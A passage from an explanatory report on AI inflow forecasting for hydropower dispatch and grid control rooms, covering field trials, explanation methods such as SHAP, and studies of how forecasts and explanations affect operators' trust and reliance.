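| Company's own | 0.88 (−10%) | 0.85 (−10%) | 0.89 (−11%) |
| Persistence | −0.81 (−76%) | 0.39 (−39%) | 0.80 (−18%) |

The AI forecast for the next day was about as good as the company's. Its clearest advantage was that it had almost no bias, while the company's forecast was about 10% too low at all three dams. If that error is steady, staff could remove most of it by dividing their forecast by 0.9. The company's forecast followed the river's rises and falls about as closely as the AI's did, so this correction might make the two equally good at Bellows Falls as well. The AI forecast also covered the next ten days, while the company's covered only one or two.

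The persistence scores look odd. Over two years, a forecast that repeats the latest reading should be too high about as often as too low, so a bias of −76% suggests that the latest readings came at hours of low flow or that the calculation was wrong.

The trial was also supposed to show whether better scheduling software raises revenue. The company planned to alternate weekly between its spreadsheet and a new model from the engineering firm Hatch. It collected only eight days of data in February and March 2025 before high flows interrupted the test, and the project ended early. Bracken and colleagues draw no conclusion about the new model's value.

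On 7 and 8 March, as the river's flow neared the most the turbines could use, inflow and generation differed from the schedule. Wilder and Bellows Falls generated more than the company had bid and earned extra revenue from 5 to 8 March. At Vernon, generation sometimes fell short of the bid, and the company often earned slightly less than it had expected. The extra revenue at the other two dams doesn't prove that the scheduling was good. The company sold the surplus at the real-time price, and a better forecast might have earned more, depending on how that price compared with the day-ahead price.

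Switching between the two forecasts every other week would probably have been too weak a test. If weekly revenue typically varies by 30% because of prices and river flow, reliably detecting a 1% gain would take more than 270 years. Adjusting for price and flow might reduce the variation to 5%, but the test would still take nearly eight years. A much quicker method is to run both forecasts through the same scheduling software for the same past days, then calculate what each schedule would have earned with the actual flows and prices.

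Upstream Tech's *HydroForecast can improve hydropower earnings by 3–6%* tests HydroForecast with a simulation of this kind, using an imaginary 18-megawatt plant in California with less than a day of storage. During the first five months of the year, when the plant earned over 75% of its revenue, HydroForecast increased revenue by 3% compared with persistence. The 6% in the title comes from the best single month. A perfect forecast would have earned only another 0.9%.

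The choice of persistence as the baseline matters because Bracken and colleagues call it "arguably" the worst possible forecast, and most companies already use something better. If a company earns 100 using persistence, it would earn 103 with HydroForecast and about 104 with a perfect forecast. A company already earning 102 could therefore gain at most 2%, and about 1% from HydroForecast. That may still be worth buying for a large company. But an 18-megawatt plant that runs at 40% of capacity and sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $3.2 million a year, so a 1% gain would leave about $32,000 to cover the subscription and staff time.

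Chinese operators report larger improvements in forecasts but, like Great River Hydro, no measured revenue. At the Yalong base, analysing inflow and preparing a plan now takes about ten minutes instead of one or two hours, and inflow forecasts are about 5% more accurate, according to a manager quoted in Xinhua's *2시간 걸리던 예측이 10분 만에...AI로 똑똑해진 中 전력망* (2026). On the Wujiang River in Guizhou, the operator of 8,695 megawatts of hydropower says its AI platform forecasts 15 days ahead and inflow accuracy reached 94.1%, up four percentage points from the previous flood season (Xinhua, *依靠AI大模型 乌江流域的“水风光”被精确“读懂*, 2026).

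The time saved is the most believable of these figures, because staff can observe it directly. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a definition or a lead time, and a comparison between two flood seasons may partly reflect easier weather in the second. The Yalong model also forecasts daily inflow up to 60 days ahead, compared with about ten days for traditional forecasts. Snow and water already in the basin give some idea of the total inflow over two months, but nobody can forecast which day in week seven will bring a storm. A dispatcher could reasonably use such a forecast to plan how full the reservoir should be, but not to schedule generation for a particular day.

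### AI in grid control rooms

Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. They forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, schedule other power stations to cover the difference, and keep more in reserve in case the forecasts are wrong. Hydropower is valuable as a reserve because a station with stored water can start within minutes.

ERCOT, which runs the grid for more than 27 million customers in Texas, uses machine learning for two of its newer forecasting problems. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast how much energy the state's batteries will hold and how much power its large flexible customers will use. Both tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps, and both update every hour. Each averages the results of seven machine learning models, with an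 LSTM providing an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

A battery forecast, like a reservoir forecast, estimates how much stored energy will be left when demand peaks. An average can hide disagreement among the seven individual forecasts, so operators should see them beside it, particularly on days unlike those in the training data.

ERCOT has also found that most of its abnormal market prices came from wrong data entering the dispatch software, which selects the power stations to run. Its current checks follow fixed rules, are slow, and could miss some problems for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a tool that uses simple statistics and machine learning to compare inputs and prices with their normal patterns. The tool has to check the inputs as well as the prices, because a very high price may be a correct response to a shortage.

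A wrong price can also waste water. If an input error raises the current price in the earlier example from $40 to $80, a dispatcher will generate now rather than wait for the evening's $70. Correcting the payments months later won't recover the water.

Errors in demand forecasts can leave people without power. On the morning of 24 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, demand on Duke Energy's system in the Carolinas was higher than forecast. Some power plants had failed in the cold and imports fell short, so the company cut off about half a million customers in rolling blackouts. The software meant to restore their power in turn then malfunctioned, and staff had to do part of the work by hand. A better forecast would have given Duke more time to find power, but it wouldn't have fixed the plants or the software.

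Reserves are the main protection against such errors. ERCOT calculates its reserve requirement once a year, and acknowledges that the result may sometimes be too low. Like a rule curve, a requirement fixed for the year can't be adjusted for next week's weather. ERCOT has suggested using machine learning to predict the need for reserves, and to warn operators about weather in which its forecasts tend to be wrong. Starting with the warnings may be safer, because a false warning would lead operators to hold some extra reserve, while a model that lowered the requirement on the wrong day could contribute to a blackout.

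More of these tools are in development. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI that supports grid operators in real time. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasting. It also reports that New York State has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

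### Guidance and binding rules

Professional bodies offer control rooms advice on AI, but the rules that constrain control rooms most are about cybersecurity. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in network operation in 2022 and completed its guide in mid-2024. The guide is for staff at system operators and deals with problems such as having too much data to follow and facing unfamiliar situations. It is a technical reference with no legal force and predates most of the AI models now on sale.

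The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. ERCOT says NERC's definitions may need revision before operators can properly run protected control systems in the cloud, where companies in other industries do most of their machine learning. Operators can buy their own computers instead, but that is expensive. A supplier whose forecast runs only in the cloud may therefore be able to advise dispatchers long before it can connect the forecast to their control systems.

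ERCOT points out that data nobody treated as sensitive may also need protection once important decisions depend on it. This applies to hydropower more than to most of the grid. A river gauge on a public website may be maintained for anglers and flood forecasters, but if a company bids hundreds of megawatts based on its readings, anyone who can alter them can change the company's schedule. The company would need to check the readings against a second gauge or against inflow calculated from the reservoir level.

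ERCOT is also interested in large language models that would interpret the state of the grid and recommend emergency actions, including cutting off power to customers. The same paper warns that such models are unreliable in critical applications because their answers are probabilistic and may not follow the laws of physics. A sensible compromise would be to have a language model find the relevant procedure and conventional software check whether the proposed action would overload a line.

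### When revenue has to give way

A dispatcher usually maximises revenue within limits that others set. The operating manual may require a flood release whatever the price of power, a licence may require a minimum flow for fish, and the grid operator may need generation in an emergency. In optimisation software these limits are constraints, so the schedule can't break them to increase profit.

The software can still show how much revenue a limit costs. Suppose a dam with a 100-metre drop must release 10 cubic metres per second through eight night hours, when power sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. That water would generate about 71 megawatt-hours, which would bring in about $2,100 more if sold in the evening at $70. A regulator might use that figure when reviewing the licence, but the dispatcher on shift can't use it to justify releasing less water than required.

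New licence terms for the three Great River Hydro dams have removed much of the company's choice about when to sell power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses private dams in the United States, generally requires each dam to release as much water as arrives and to keep its reservoir within half a foot (15 centimetres) of a target level. In return, the company gets a fixed number of "flex hours" each month, when it may release more water than arrives to sell power at high prices or help in an emergency. It must follow rules on how quickly the flow rises and falls, and on refilling the reservoir afterwards.

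Inflow forecasts now help the company comply with its licence as well as earn money. On a reservoir of 10 square kilometres, the half-foot margin is about 1.5 million cubic metres of water, so an inflow error of 50 cubic metres per second would use it up in a little over eight hours. Bracken and colleagues calculated the chance that the company would break the limit if it released the forecast inflow without correcting it during the day. When the reservoir started at the target level, the chance was below 10% for all three forecasts up to three days ahead. When the reservoir started the second day at the level left by the first day's error, the chance that day rose to as much as 25% with the traditional commercial forecast. In practice, operators correct the release during the day, which is why they use no forecast beyond two days.

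Longer forecasts may have a new use in scheduling flex hours. If the price is $100 today and a dispatcher has one flex hour left, they should save it if a higher price is likely later in the month and there will be enough water to use the hour then. The AI forecast's ten-day range could help with that decision, although the trial didn't test this.

Regulators settle most of these conflicts years before a shift begins. Great River Hydro's relicensing, for example, started in 2012. *Forecast and Intelligence Enabled Reservoir Operations for Energy-Water Resilience* (Sun, Calderon and Hansen, 2026) advocates a more flexible system, in which current needs rather than fixed priorities decide how power, irrigation and wildlife share the water. The paper is right that water and power forecasts are poorly coordinated. But fixed priorities let a supervisor act during a night shift without first negotiating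 with farmers, fish biologists and grid operators. A more flexible system would need to specify who ranks the needs on a given night, and it should probably exclude flood safety from the negotiation.

Generation schedules also affect people downstream who have no part in the power market. Below the Alto Lindoso dam, the river depends mainly on when the turbines run, and flood forecasters often don't know the schedule. *Integrating Explicit Dam Release Prediction into Fluvial Forecasting Systems* tries to predict it, using one neural network to forecast the electricity price an hour ahead and an LSTM to forecast the turbine flow. The LSTM's average error was about 4 cubic metres per second. This low error may partly reflect the fact that a turbine running now will often still be running in an hour. The hourly price on its own had almost no linear relationship with the release, and the data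 contained no spills. For a warning service, a message from the operator with tomorrow's schedule would be simpler and more reliable than a prediction.

### Why adoption has been slow

The trials make hydropower companies' doubts about unproven technology look reasonable. After nearly two years of testing, Great River Hydro found that an AI forecast was about as good as its own for the next day, but it still doesn't know whether buying the forecast would raise revenue. The vendor's simulation suggests that a company with a decent forecast could gain only another percent or two. Such a company loses little money by adopting slowly, although it may miss out on a better flood forecast or on saving a few hours of staff time each week.

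Data is a more practical obstacle. *AI-Enhanced Hydropower Systems* lists unclear data ownership among the barriers, and on a river with several companies, one may hold the release records that another needs to train a model. ERCOT says its data is often incomplete, inconsistent and scattered among departments. It also has few staff with machine learning experience, because it has traditionally hired people who understand power systems. A small hydropower company probably has even fewer, but somebody still has to retune the model as the grid, the river and the licence change.

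The other difficulty is reconstructing a decision afterwards. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven results and a lack of auditable records are holding back wider use, and quotes an expert who believes most utilities couldn't trace what information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did. A dispatcher who breaches a licence limit has to explain the release to a regulator. A spreadsheet shows the inflow and price behind that release. An AI scheduling tool needs to save at least the forecast as it stood at the time, the model version, the options it offered and the one the dispatcher chose.

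## What an explanation can and cannot tell an operator

A dam operator who sees a forecast inflow of 310 cubic metres per second, on a river that usually carries 100, will want to know where the number came from. Software can explain the forecast in several ways, but most of these explanations describe only how the river model used its inputs, so they can be correct even when the forecast is badly wrong.

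### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution divides the forecast among its inputs, for example by crediting 150 of the extra 210 cubic metres per second to rain and 60 to wet soil. A "what if" display reruns the model with a changed input, such as half the rain. A list of similar past events shows what the river did after comparable storms. A verbal explanation gives a cause, such as heavy rain on saturated ground.

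Two other displays show how far off the forecast might be. An uncertainty range might run from 220 to 430, and a record of past performance might show that 14 of the last 20 forecasts above 250 were too low. Neither explains why the forecast is 310, but an operator deciding whether to rely on it would probably learn more from them than from an explanation.

### How SHAP divides a forecast

SHAP, the most used attribution method, applies a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from a baseline forecast and adds the inputs one at a time, recording how much each changes the result. The order matters, so it averages over every possible order. Suppose a model gives these inflows, in cubic metres per second:

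| Rain | Soil | Inflow |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 100 |
| Heavy | Ordinary | 220 |
| None | Wet | 130 |
| Heavy | Wet | 310 |

Adding the rain first raises the inflow by 120, and the wet soil then adds 90. Adding the soil first raises it by 30, and the rain then adds 180. The averages are

rain = (120 + 180) / 2 = 150

soil = (90 + 30) / 2 = 60

and they add up to the full rise of 210.

Testing every combination of two inputs takes only four model runs, but real models have far more inputs. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman, 2026) explains an LSTM that takes 14 weather and soil variables for each of 365 days, or 5,110 numbers. No computer could try every combination, so software approximates. To leave an input out, it usually substitutes values from other days, which can create weather that never occurs, such as a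 cloudburst under a clear sky. The model's response to that impossible day still affects the explanation.

Fan, Lu and Gangrade (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reservoir Inflow Forecasting*, judged SHAP too slow for many reservoirs and lead times, so they used integrated gradients instead. This method moves all the inputs together from a baseline to today's values in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the forecast is to each input along the way. They averaged the results over 100 baselines drawn from past data, because the common baseline of zero for every input often doesn't represent a realistic day.

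### What the division leaves out

In the example, 60 of the extra 210 cubic metres per second arise only because heavy rain falls on wet soil. SHAP assigns half of that to each input, so the chart doesn't show that it comes from the combination. The chart also doesn't show what would happen if the rain didn't come. An operator who subtracted the 150 attributed to rain from the forecast of 310 would expect 160, but the model's forecast without rain is 130.

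The result also depends on the baseline. If the software starts from a typical winter day, when the soil is already wet, the baseline is 130. The software then attributes the whole rise of 180 to rain and none to soil. Both charts are correct, so a display has to show which baseline it uses.

A larger omission is that the chart does not show whether the rain forecast is right. SHAP takes the forecast rain as given, so the chart would look the same if only half of that rain fell. Before the December 2025 floods in the Pacific Northwest, for example, weather forecasts disagreed about how much rain would fall. An attribution chart could have attributed most of the predicted rise to rain under any of those forecasts, without helping an operator choose between them.

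The chart also can't show whether the model represents the physics correctly. Even if the real river would rise to 450, the contributions still add up to the model's forecast of 310. When an LSTM is near the highest flow it can predict, the chart attributes almost none of the forecast to extra rain, so an operator might conclude that the extra rain didn't matter.

### Attribution at real reservoirs

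Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, trained LSTMs to predict daily releases from 30 reservoirs in the Upper Colorado River Basin, using the previous week's storage, inflow, rain and temperature. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) was at least 0.69 at every reservoir. SHAP ranked inflow as the most influential input at small reservoirs and storage as the most influential at large ones, which makes sense because a small reservoir has little room to hold water back.

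The researchers checked some of these results by retraining the model with fewer inputs. At one reservoir where SHAP had given large shares to both inflow and storage, the model scored 0.66 with inflow alone, 0.62 with storage alone, and 0.92 with both. At another, SHAP had ranked storage first, but a model that used only storage predicted poorly.

Even when a chart credits "storage and inflow", which looks like hydrological reasoning, the model may mostly be repeating yesterday's release. By the storage equation, release is roughly inflow minus the change in storage, so a model given a week of storage and inflow data can estimate what the operators released yesterday and predict something similar. Because the model learned from operators' past decisions, no explanation of it can show whether those decisions were right.

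The inflow models' attributions mostly fit the local climate. In the 12 reservoirs that Fan, Lu and Gangrade studied, past inflow accounted for more than half of the total importance in snow-fed Colorado and the Dakotas, while rain was the most important input in Texas, Missouri and Iowa. *AGFormer* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts inflow to 30 Upper Colorado reservoirs with a network that also learns links between the reservoirs. Seven days ahead, its NSE was above 0.75 at 20 of the 30. Past inflow accounted for about 80% of the importance, followed by temperature and then rain, as expected where most of the water comes from melting snow.

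These percentages are averages over all days, most of which had no storm. Even if past inflow averages 80% over several years, one night's rain can fill the reservoir. Rain can also matter mainly in combination with another factor, such as the wet soil in the example. *Advancing subseasonal reservoir inflow forecasts using an explainable machine learning method* (2023) found that rain contributed significantly to forecasts up to 30 days ahead through its interaction with temperature and past inflow. The model's NSE was above 0.75 at 29 of 30 reservoirs for forecasts one day ahead, but at only about half of them for forecasts 15 days ahead.

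Attributions can also help developers find out why accuracy changes with lead time. At one Californian reservoir, the 2025 model was more accurate on day six than on day five, and the attributions showed it relying less on its own earlier inflow predictions and more on rain. But the test used observed weather instead of a forecast. In live operation, the model would need a rain forecast made six days ahead, which would be one of its least dependable inputs.

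The network in *AGFormer* learns weighted links between reservoirs, which a display could draw as arrows, with thicker arrows for larger weights. Fan, Hu and colleagues caution that these weights don't measure how much water flows from one reservoir to another. They may reflect shared weather, and when several upstream reservoirs behave alike, the network tends to put most of the weight on one of them. An operator who saw only a thin arrow from an upstream dam could wrongly conclude that its releases didn't matter.

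Another Oak Ridge study, *Explainable machine learning model for multi-step forecasting of reservoir inflow* (2023), combined SHAP with uncertainty ranges, and its 90% ranges contained 90% of the data. That is a good overall result, but the ranges could still fail in floods. A 90% range may miss on about 36 days a year, and every flood day could be among them. The HydroForecast charts on the poster by Read and colleagues show a 50% range. The top of that band is a poor guide to the worst case, because about one outcome in four should be above it.

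### Turning attributions into types of flood

Levinkopf and colleagues tried to replace thousands of SHAP values with a few terms that a flood forecaster would use. They trained an LSTM on 5,203 basins around the world and selected the days with the highest 10% of flows. For each day, they summarised the SHAP values over seven periods, from the last three days to the second half of the past year. They recorded whether each input raised or lowered the forecast, how strongly, when, and whether the effect came from one day or many.

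An algorithm then sorted the days into six groups, which the researchers named after their main causes, such as delayed snowmelt, wet-soil storms and convective flash floods (caused by sudden, intense rain). Each group contains events that the model treats alike, even if the weather differed. The same storm could be put in different groups over a paved city and over sandy soil, because the model forecasts a flood in only one of the two places.

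To test whether six groups were enough, the researchers trained a simpler model to reproduce the LSTM's forecasts from them. It estimates the probability *p* that a day belongs to each group and combines the probabilities using weights *w* and a constant *b* that depend on the basin:

flow = *b* + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₆*p*₆

The simple model's median NSE was 0.70 when scored against the LSTM's forecasts, while the LSTM's own median was about 0.60 when scored against observations from real rivers. The 0.70 therefore measures how well the simple model copies the LSTM, not how accurate the LSTM is. Levinkopf and colleagues warn of "interpretable misinformation", in which an error the LSTM makes regularly gets a convincing explanation. They recommend judging explanations alongside the LSTM's past errors.

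The copy scored above 0.7 in only half of the basins, although some of the low scores came from rivers whose flow hardly varies, where tiny errors sharply lower NSE. Large floods are a more serious concern. The six probabilities add up to 1, so the copy's forecast can't exceed *b* plus the basin's largest weight, a ceiling like the LSTM's. A larger storm can raise that forecast only by changing the probabilities, so a "70% wet-soil storm" may reflect the flood's size as well as its cause. The test also included many fairly ordinary days, since the highest 10% of flows covers about 36 days a year.

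No operator appears to have used the Oak Ridge attributions or the six flood types in a real decision. A hydrologist who co-wrote the flood study and works closely with water authorities checked the group names against sample days, but the team left evaluation by the authorities for later. The University of Michigan's *Forecast-Informed Flexible Reservoir System Modeling Enabled by Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a project with the US Bureau of Reclamation that also leaves explainable AI and display tools for its next phase.

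The displays now on sale are simpler. Upstream Tech's *Frequent weather forecast updates enhance flow predictions in HydroForecast Short-Term* describes a dashboard that shows when each weather input started and when it became available, and lets users review past forecasts. An operator can see from this that a forecast used yesterday's rain prediction, which may be more useful at night than knowing that an explanation tool attributed 71% of the forecast to rain.

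### Whether hydrologists oversell explanations

In *How much X is in XAI*, Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues (2024) argue that explainable AI (XAI) is less new than its supporters suggest. Many of its methods resemble sensitivity analysis, in which modellers change an input and see how the output responds. Their main objection is that explaining a model has little value if the relationships it learned don't reflect how water moves. They think this is common because developers pursue accuracy with models that have thousands or millions of poorly defined parameters.

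The University of Adelaide's *XAI benefits to hydrological modelling obscured by hype* (2024) gives an example from earlier work by Maier and colleagues. Their model predicted a creek's flow very well, but it treated rainfall as reducing the flow. Maier sees no point in explaining models like that. But finding the fault required examining how the model used rainfall, which is a good reason for developers to have explanations. An operator on a night shift can't retrain the model, so the same discovery would only be a reason to use another forecast.

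A negative contribution from rain isn't always a fault. If the baseline is an average day, rain should have a negative contribution on a dry day. Recent rain also has a negative contribution in one of the six flood types, which Levinkopf and colleagues interpret as a sign of a river fed by slow drainage from the ground. A what-if run can help distinguish these cases from faults. If adding rain to the input lowers the forecast flow, and the rain isn't turning to snow, the model is probably wrong.

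The critics don't reject explanation altogether. Two of them, Saman Razavi and Hoshin Gupta, also worked on *On Robustness of the Explanatory Power of Machine Learning Models* (Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an explanation method based on sensitivity analysis.

No one seems to have replied directly to Maier and colleagues' article, but other hydrologists have taken different positions. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) examined an LSTM's internal state in two river basins, one of them snowy, and found patterns that matched hydrologists' qualitative understanding. This shows that an LSTM can learn something like real water storage, but two basins are too few to establish that it usually does.

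Beven (2026), in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, argues that how a model achieves its accuracy isn't important if the only aim is better prediction, as in flood forecasting that adapts to new measurements. It matters when the climate or the basin changes and the river behaves in ways absent from the training data. This distinction makes sense for an operator. In an ordinary high flow, the model's record at that dam is better evidence than any explanation. In an unprecedented flood, or after a major change in the basin, the record is a much weaker guide, and it becomes important whether the model has the physics right.

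### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its forecast, and plausible if it makes sense to a hydrologist. "Heavy rain on saturated ground" would be a plausible explanation for most winter floods, however the model produced its forecast.

An explanation can be hard to read and still describe a model accurately. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) used SHAP to compare an LSTM with a Transformer, another type of neural network. At one well, the Transformer's chart clearly showed pumping lowering the groundwater and recharge raising it, while the LSTM's contributions sometimes jumped. The paper concludes that the LSTM is harder to interpret. But if the LSTM did respond erratically, its chart showed that accurately, and a smoother chart would have been misleading.

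The simplest test of faithfulness is whether the contributions add up to the forecast. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which deals with energy systems, measures this as

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared difference between forecast and sum) / (variance of the forecasts)

where the sum is the baseline plus all the contributions. A low score shows that the approximation is poor, but a high one proves little. In the rain and soil example, crediting rain with 60 and soil with 150 would also add up to 210 and get a perfect score.

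The same paper measures stability by changing the inputs slightly and recalculating the contributions. If two contributions went from 150 and 60 to 140 and 70, the stability score would be about 0.91, where 1 means no change. Large changes in the contributions are a warning, but either the explanation or the model could be unstable. Comparing the forecasts from before and after the input change helps to tell which. If the forecast hardly moved but the contributions changed a lot, an operator shouldn't put much weight on the chart.

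A stronger test is to change the inputs shown as important in the explanation and see how much the forecast changes. If rain accounts for most of the rise in the chart, removing the rain should lower the forecast far more than drying the soil. In the example, removing the rain lowers it by 180 and drying the soil lowers it by 90. Repeating the test over many storms shows whether the chart generally identifies the inputs that affect the forecast. Retraining the model without an input, as in the Oak Ridge release study, tests something slightly different, because the retrained model may learn to use the remaining inputs in a new way.

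Developers can also test an explanation method by applying it to a process-based model, whose workings they know, and checking whether the contributions match the model's equations. Or they could scramble an LSTM's learned weights and rerun the method. If the chart still attributes the forecast to rain and wet soil in a plausible way, that pattern doesn't come from what the model learned.

An explanation could pass all these tests even if the model has the physics wrong, so the model must be tested separately. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* extracts an LSTM's response to a burst of rain, including how that response varies with the delay after the rain and changes over time. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, compares an LSTM's behaviour with responses estimated from real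 rainfall and river measurements. If a storm raises the real river for two days but the modelled river for six, a faithful explanation will accurately describe how the model works, but the model will still be wrong about the river.

A language model that turns SHAP values into sentences can introduce its own errors, so verbal explanations need one more check. In the example, the contributions are 150 for rain and 60 for soil, so a sentence attributing most of the rise to saturated soil would contradict them. Software could compare each cause in the text with the numbers before displaying the text. Whether people notice such mistakes themselves depends on how explanations affect their trust.

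### Choosing an explanation for the question

| Operator's question | Most useful display | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs produced this forecast? | Feature attribution, with its baseline stated | Whether those inputs are right |
| What if the storm is weaker or arrives on drier ground? | What-if run | How likely that is |
| Is the rain forecast right? | Several weather forecasts, then radar and gauges as rain falls | How the river will respond |
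| How high could the inflow go? | Uncertainty range, tested on floods | Risks that the model leaves out, such as an upstream release |
| How good is the model in this situation? | Its errors in past forecasts of the same kind and lead time | Floods larger than any in the record |
| Has this happened here before? | Similar past events, with the measured flows | Whether the basin has changed since |
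| What should the log or the public warning give as the cause? | Verbal explanation, checked against the numbers | Whether the forecast is right |

The most practical question is often how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the operator has to open a gate if inflow exceeds 250 cubic metres per second. With wet soil, the model predicts 130 without rain and 310 with the forecast rain. If predicted inflow rises roughly linearly with rain, it reaches 250 at about two-thirds of the forecast amount. The operator can then count how many members of the weather ensemble forecast at least that much rain.

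## How explanations change operators' trust and reliance

An accurate explanation of a forecast can still lead an operator to a worse decision. To detect this, researchers have to measure reliance (whether people act on the advice) as well as trust (what they believe about the tool), but most studies of explanation displays measure only trust. No published trial appears to have tested whether explained AI forecasts change dam operators' decisions in a real or simulated flood, so the evidence comes from related work, some of it in fields quite different from dam operation.

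### Measuring reliance

A tester asks the operator for a decision, shows them the AI's advice, and asks again. The most informative cases are those where the operator and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. Suppose the operator is initially wrong and the AI right in 20 cases, and the reverse is true in 10.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operator first wrong, switches to the AI's correct advice | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
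| Operator first right, holds firm against the AI's wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 19 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The share of good advice that the operator accepts (relative positive AI reliance) rises from 75% to 90%, while the share of bad advice that the operator resists (relative positive self-reliance) falls from 40% to 30%. Accepting too little good advice is under-reliance, and resisting too little bad advice is over-reliance. Appropriate reliance requires both shares to be high.

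Tests of explanations should report dangerous cases separately, because a count of better and worse decisions can hide a serious mistake. Suppose explanations improve three of an operator's decisions, each saving a little water, but worsen the response to a flood the operator had seen coming. The explanations prevent three mistakes and cause one, so they help overall if all four are equally harmful. They do harm overall if the flood mistake is more than three times as harmful as each of the others.

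Someone who always followed the AI would get 20 of the 30 cases right. The operator gets slightly fewer right without explanations and slightly more with them. Most of the improvement could therefore come from following the AI more often, without the operator getting any better at telling when it is wrong.

Ten cases are far too few to show a real change in self-reliance, since a drop from four to three could easily be chance. A tester would need about 350 such cases with explanations and another 350 without to distinguish 40% from 30% reliably.

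### Why reservoir managers follow models or don't

Reservoir managers had to decide how much to rely on computer models long before AI forecasts existed. For *Use of Reservoir Operation Optimization Methods in Practice*, Pianosi, Dobson and Wagener (2020) surveyed ten water companies that own 88% of the water supply storage in England and Wales. All ten had rule curves but mostly used them informally, and they relied heavily on expert judgement. Most used simulation software to predict the effects of a possible action. Only two reported using software that calculates the best action in real time, and the researchers suspect that these two meant software for sharing water among sources.

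The managers' main worry about simulation software was that it might be unrealistic. One consultant the researchers interviewed said optimisation makes this problem worse, because it assumes that the whole system works perfectly and so recommends decisions that are too risky. An operator who knows that a valve sticks can allow for it when reading a simulation, but would find it harder to adjust a single recommended release. Another consultant complained that clients followed the rule curves they were given either rigidly or not at all, which sounds like over-reliance by some clients and under-reliance by others.

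The managers said they would most value being able to interact with optimisation software and to manipulate and visualise its results. This gives some support to what-if displays. However, the survey recorded what people said about their work, not what they did, and it dealt with water supply rather than floods. Many respondents worked in planning departments, separate from the staff who run the reservoirs. One said that optimisation would become applicable if regulators approved of it and many other companies used it, and no explanation of a forecast can provide either.

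*NASA Impacts and Benefits Assessment from Improved Streamflow Forecasts* (Quebbeman, Van Houtven and colleagues, 2020) found that past forecast errors had made operators in Colorado cautious. Farmers and rafters complain when promised water doesn't arrive, so operators promise less than they expect to have. The Dolores Water Conservancy District, for example, bases its irrigation promises on an inflow that has a 70% chance of being exceeded, according to the forecast.

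This caution may be reasonable, although the researchers regard it as a bias that wastes part of the value of better forecasts. Promising an amount of water that has a 70% chance of being available is the best policy if each promised unit that fails to arrive does about 2.3 times as much harm as each unit that arrives unannounced. A farmer who has already planted a crop might well think that ratio is too low. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an operator relies too little on a forecast without knowing how much harm each kind of error does.

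The same study gives a good reason to leave operators some freedom. At the district's McPhee Reservoir, an optimisation model came close to the operators' historical results only when the researchers gave it perfect knowledge of future inflows. They infer that the operators were using information the model lacked, such as their own experience, weather forecasts, forecasters' opinions and ground measurements. A display that persuaded operators to follow the model more closely could have made their decisions worse.

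### Games with operators and forecasters

The nearest thing to a trial with dam operators is a computer game that Quebbeman and colleagues built for Denver Water, the city's water utility. Three of its operators played 67 simulated runoff seasons at Dillon Reservoir, planning releases and diversions month by month from March to the end of June, and the game recorded every decision. The forecasts had four levels of skill, from a historical average to an official forecast whose bias and uncertainty the researchers had reduced by 30%.

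Better forecasts had no clear effect on the reservoir's level in June. One operator kept the water higher than the other two did at every level of forecast skill, so personal style made a more visible difference than forecast quality. Better forecasts did seem to prevent some of the highest water levels, and they reduced how much water operators sent through a tunnel to the Denver side of the mountains.

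The game involved no AI and no explanations, and its goals concerned water supply and recreation more than floods. The researchers also didn't tell the operators how good each forecast was, so the results can't show whether operators would have acted more boldly on a forecast they knew was reliable, which is the most important question for an explanation display.

*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) used a larger game to test whether information about uncertainty changes decisions. The 98 players were at a scientific conference session whose audience included forecasters, decision-makers, researchers and students. They had to protect a town from a river that flooded above 3.9 metres. Opening a gate to divert the water onto farmland cost 2,000 tokens in compensation, and leaving it closed during a flood cost 7,000. By the cost-loss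 rule, players should have opened the gate when the chance of a flood was above 2,000/7,000, or about 29%.

Players first saw six forecasts that gave the expected water level, an error band and the probability of flooding. They then saw the same six in a different order, but four of them now gave only the expected level. The table shows how many players opened the gate in those four cases.

| Expected level | Chance of flood | Opened the gate, knowing the uncertainty | Opened the gate, knowing only the level |
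|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 m | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| 3.58 m | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 m | 24% | 44% | 10% |

Keeping the gate closed was the better choice in all four cases, and most players kept it closed when they knew the probability. When they knew only the expected level, they based their decision on how close that level was to 3.9 metres, and most opened the gate in the two cases with the lowest risk.

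In the first game, the majority's choice agreed with the cost-loss rule in all six cases. Ramos and colleagues count only four of those choices as optimal because they judge each one by what happened next, although a sensible decision can turn out badly. In one case, a flood followed a forecast that gave it a 20% chance.

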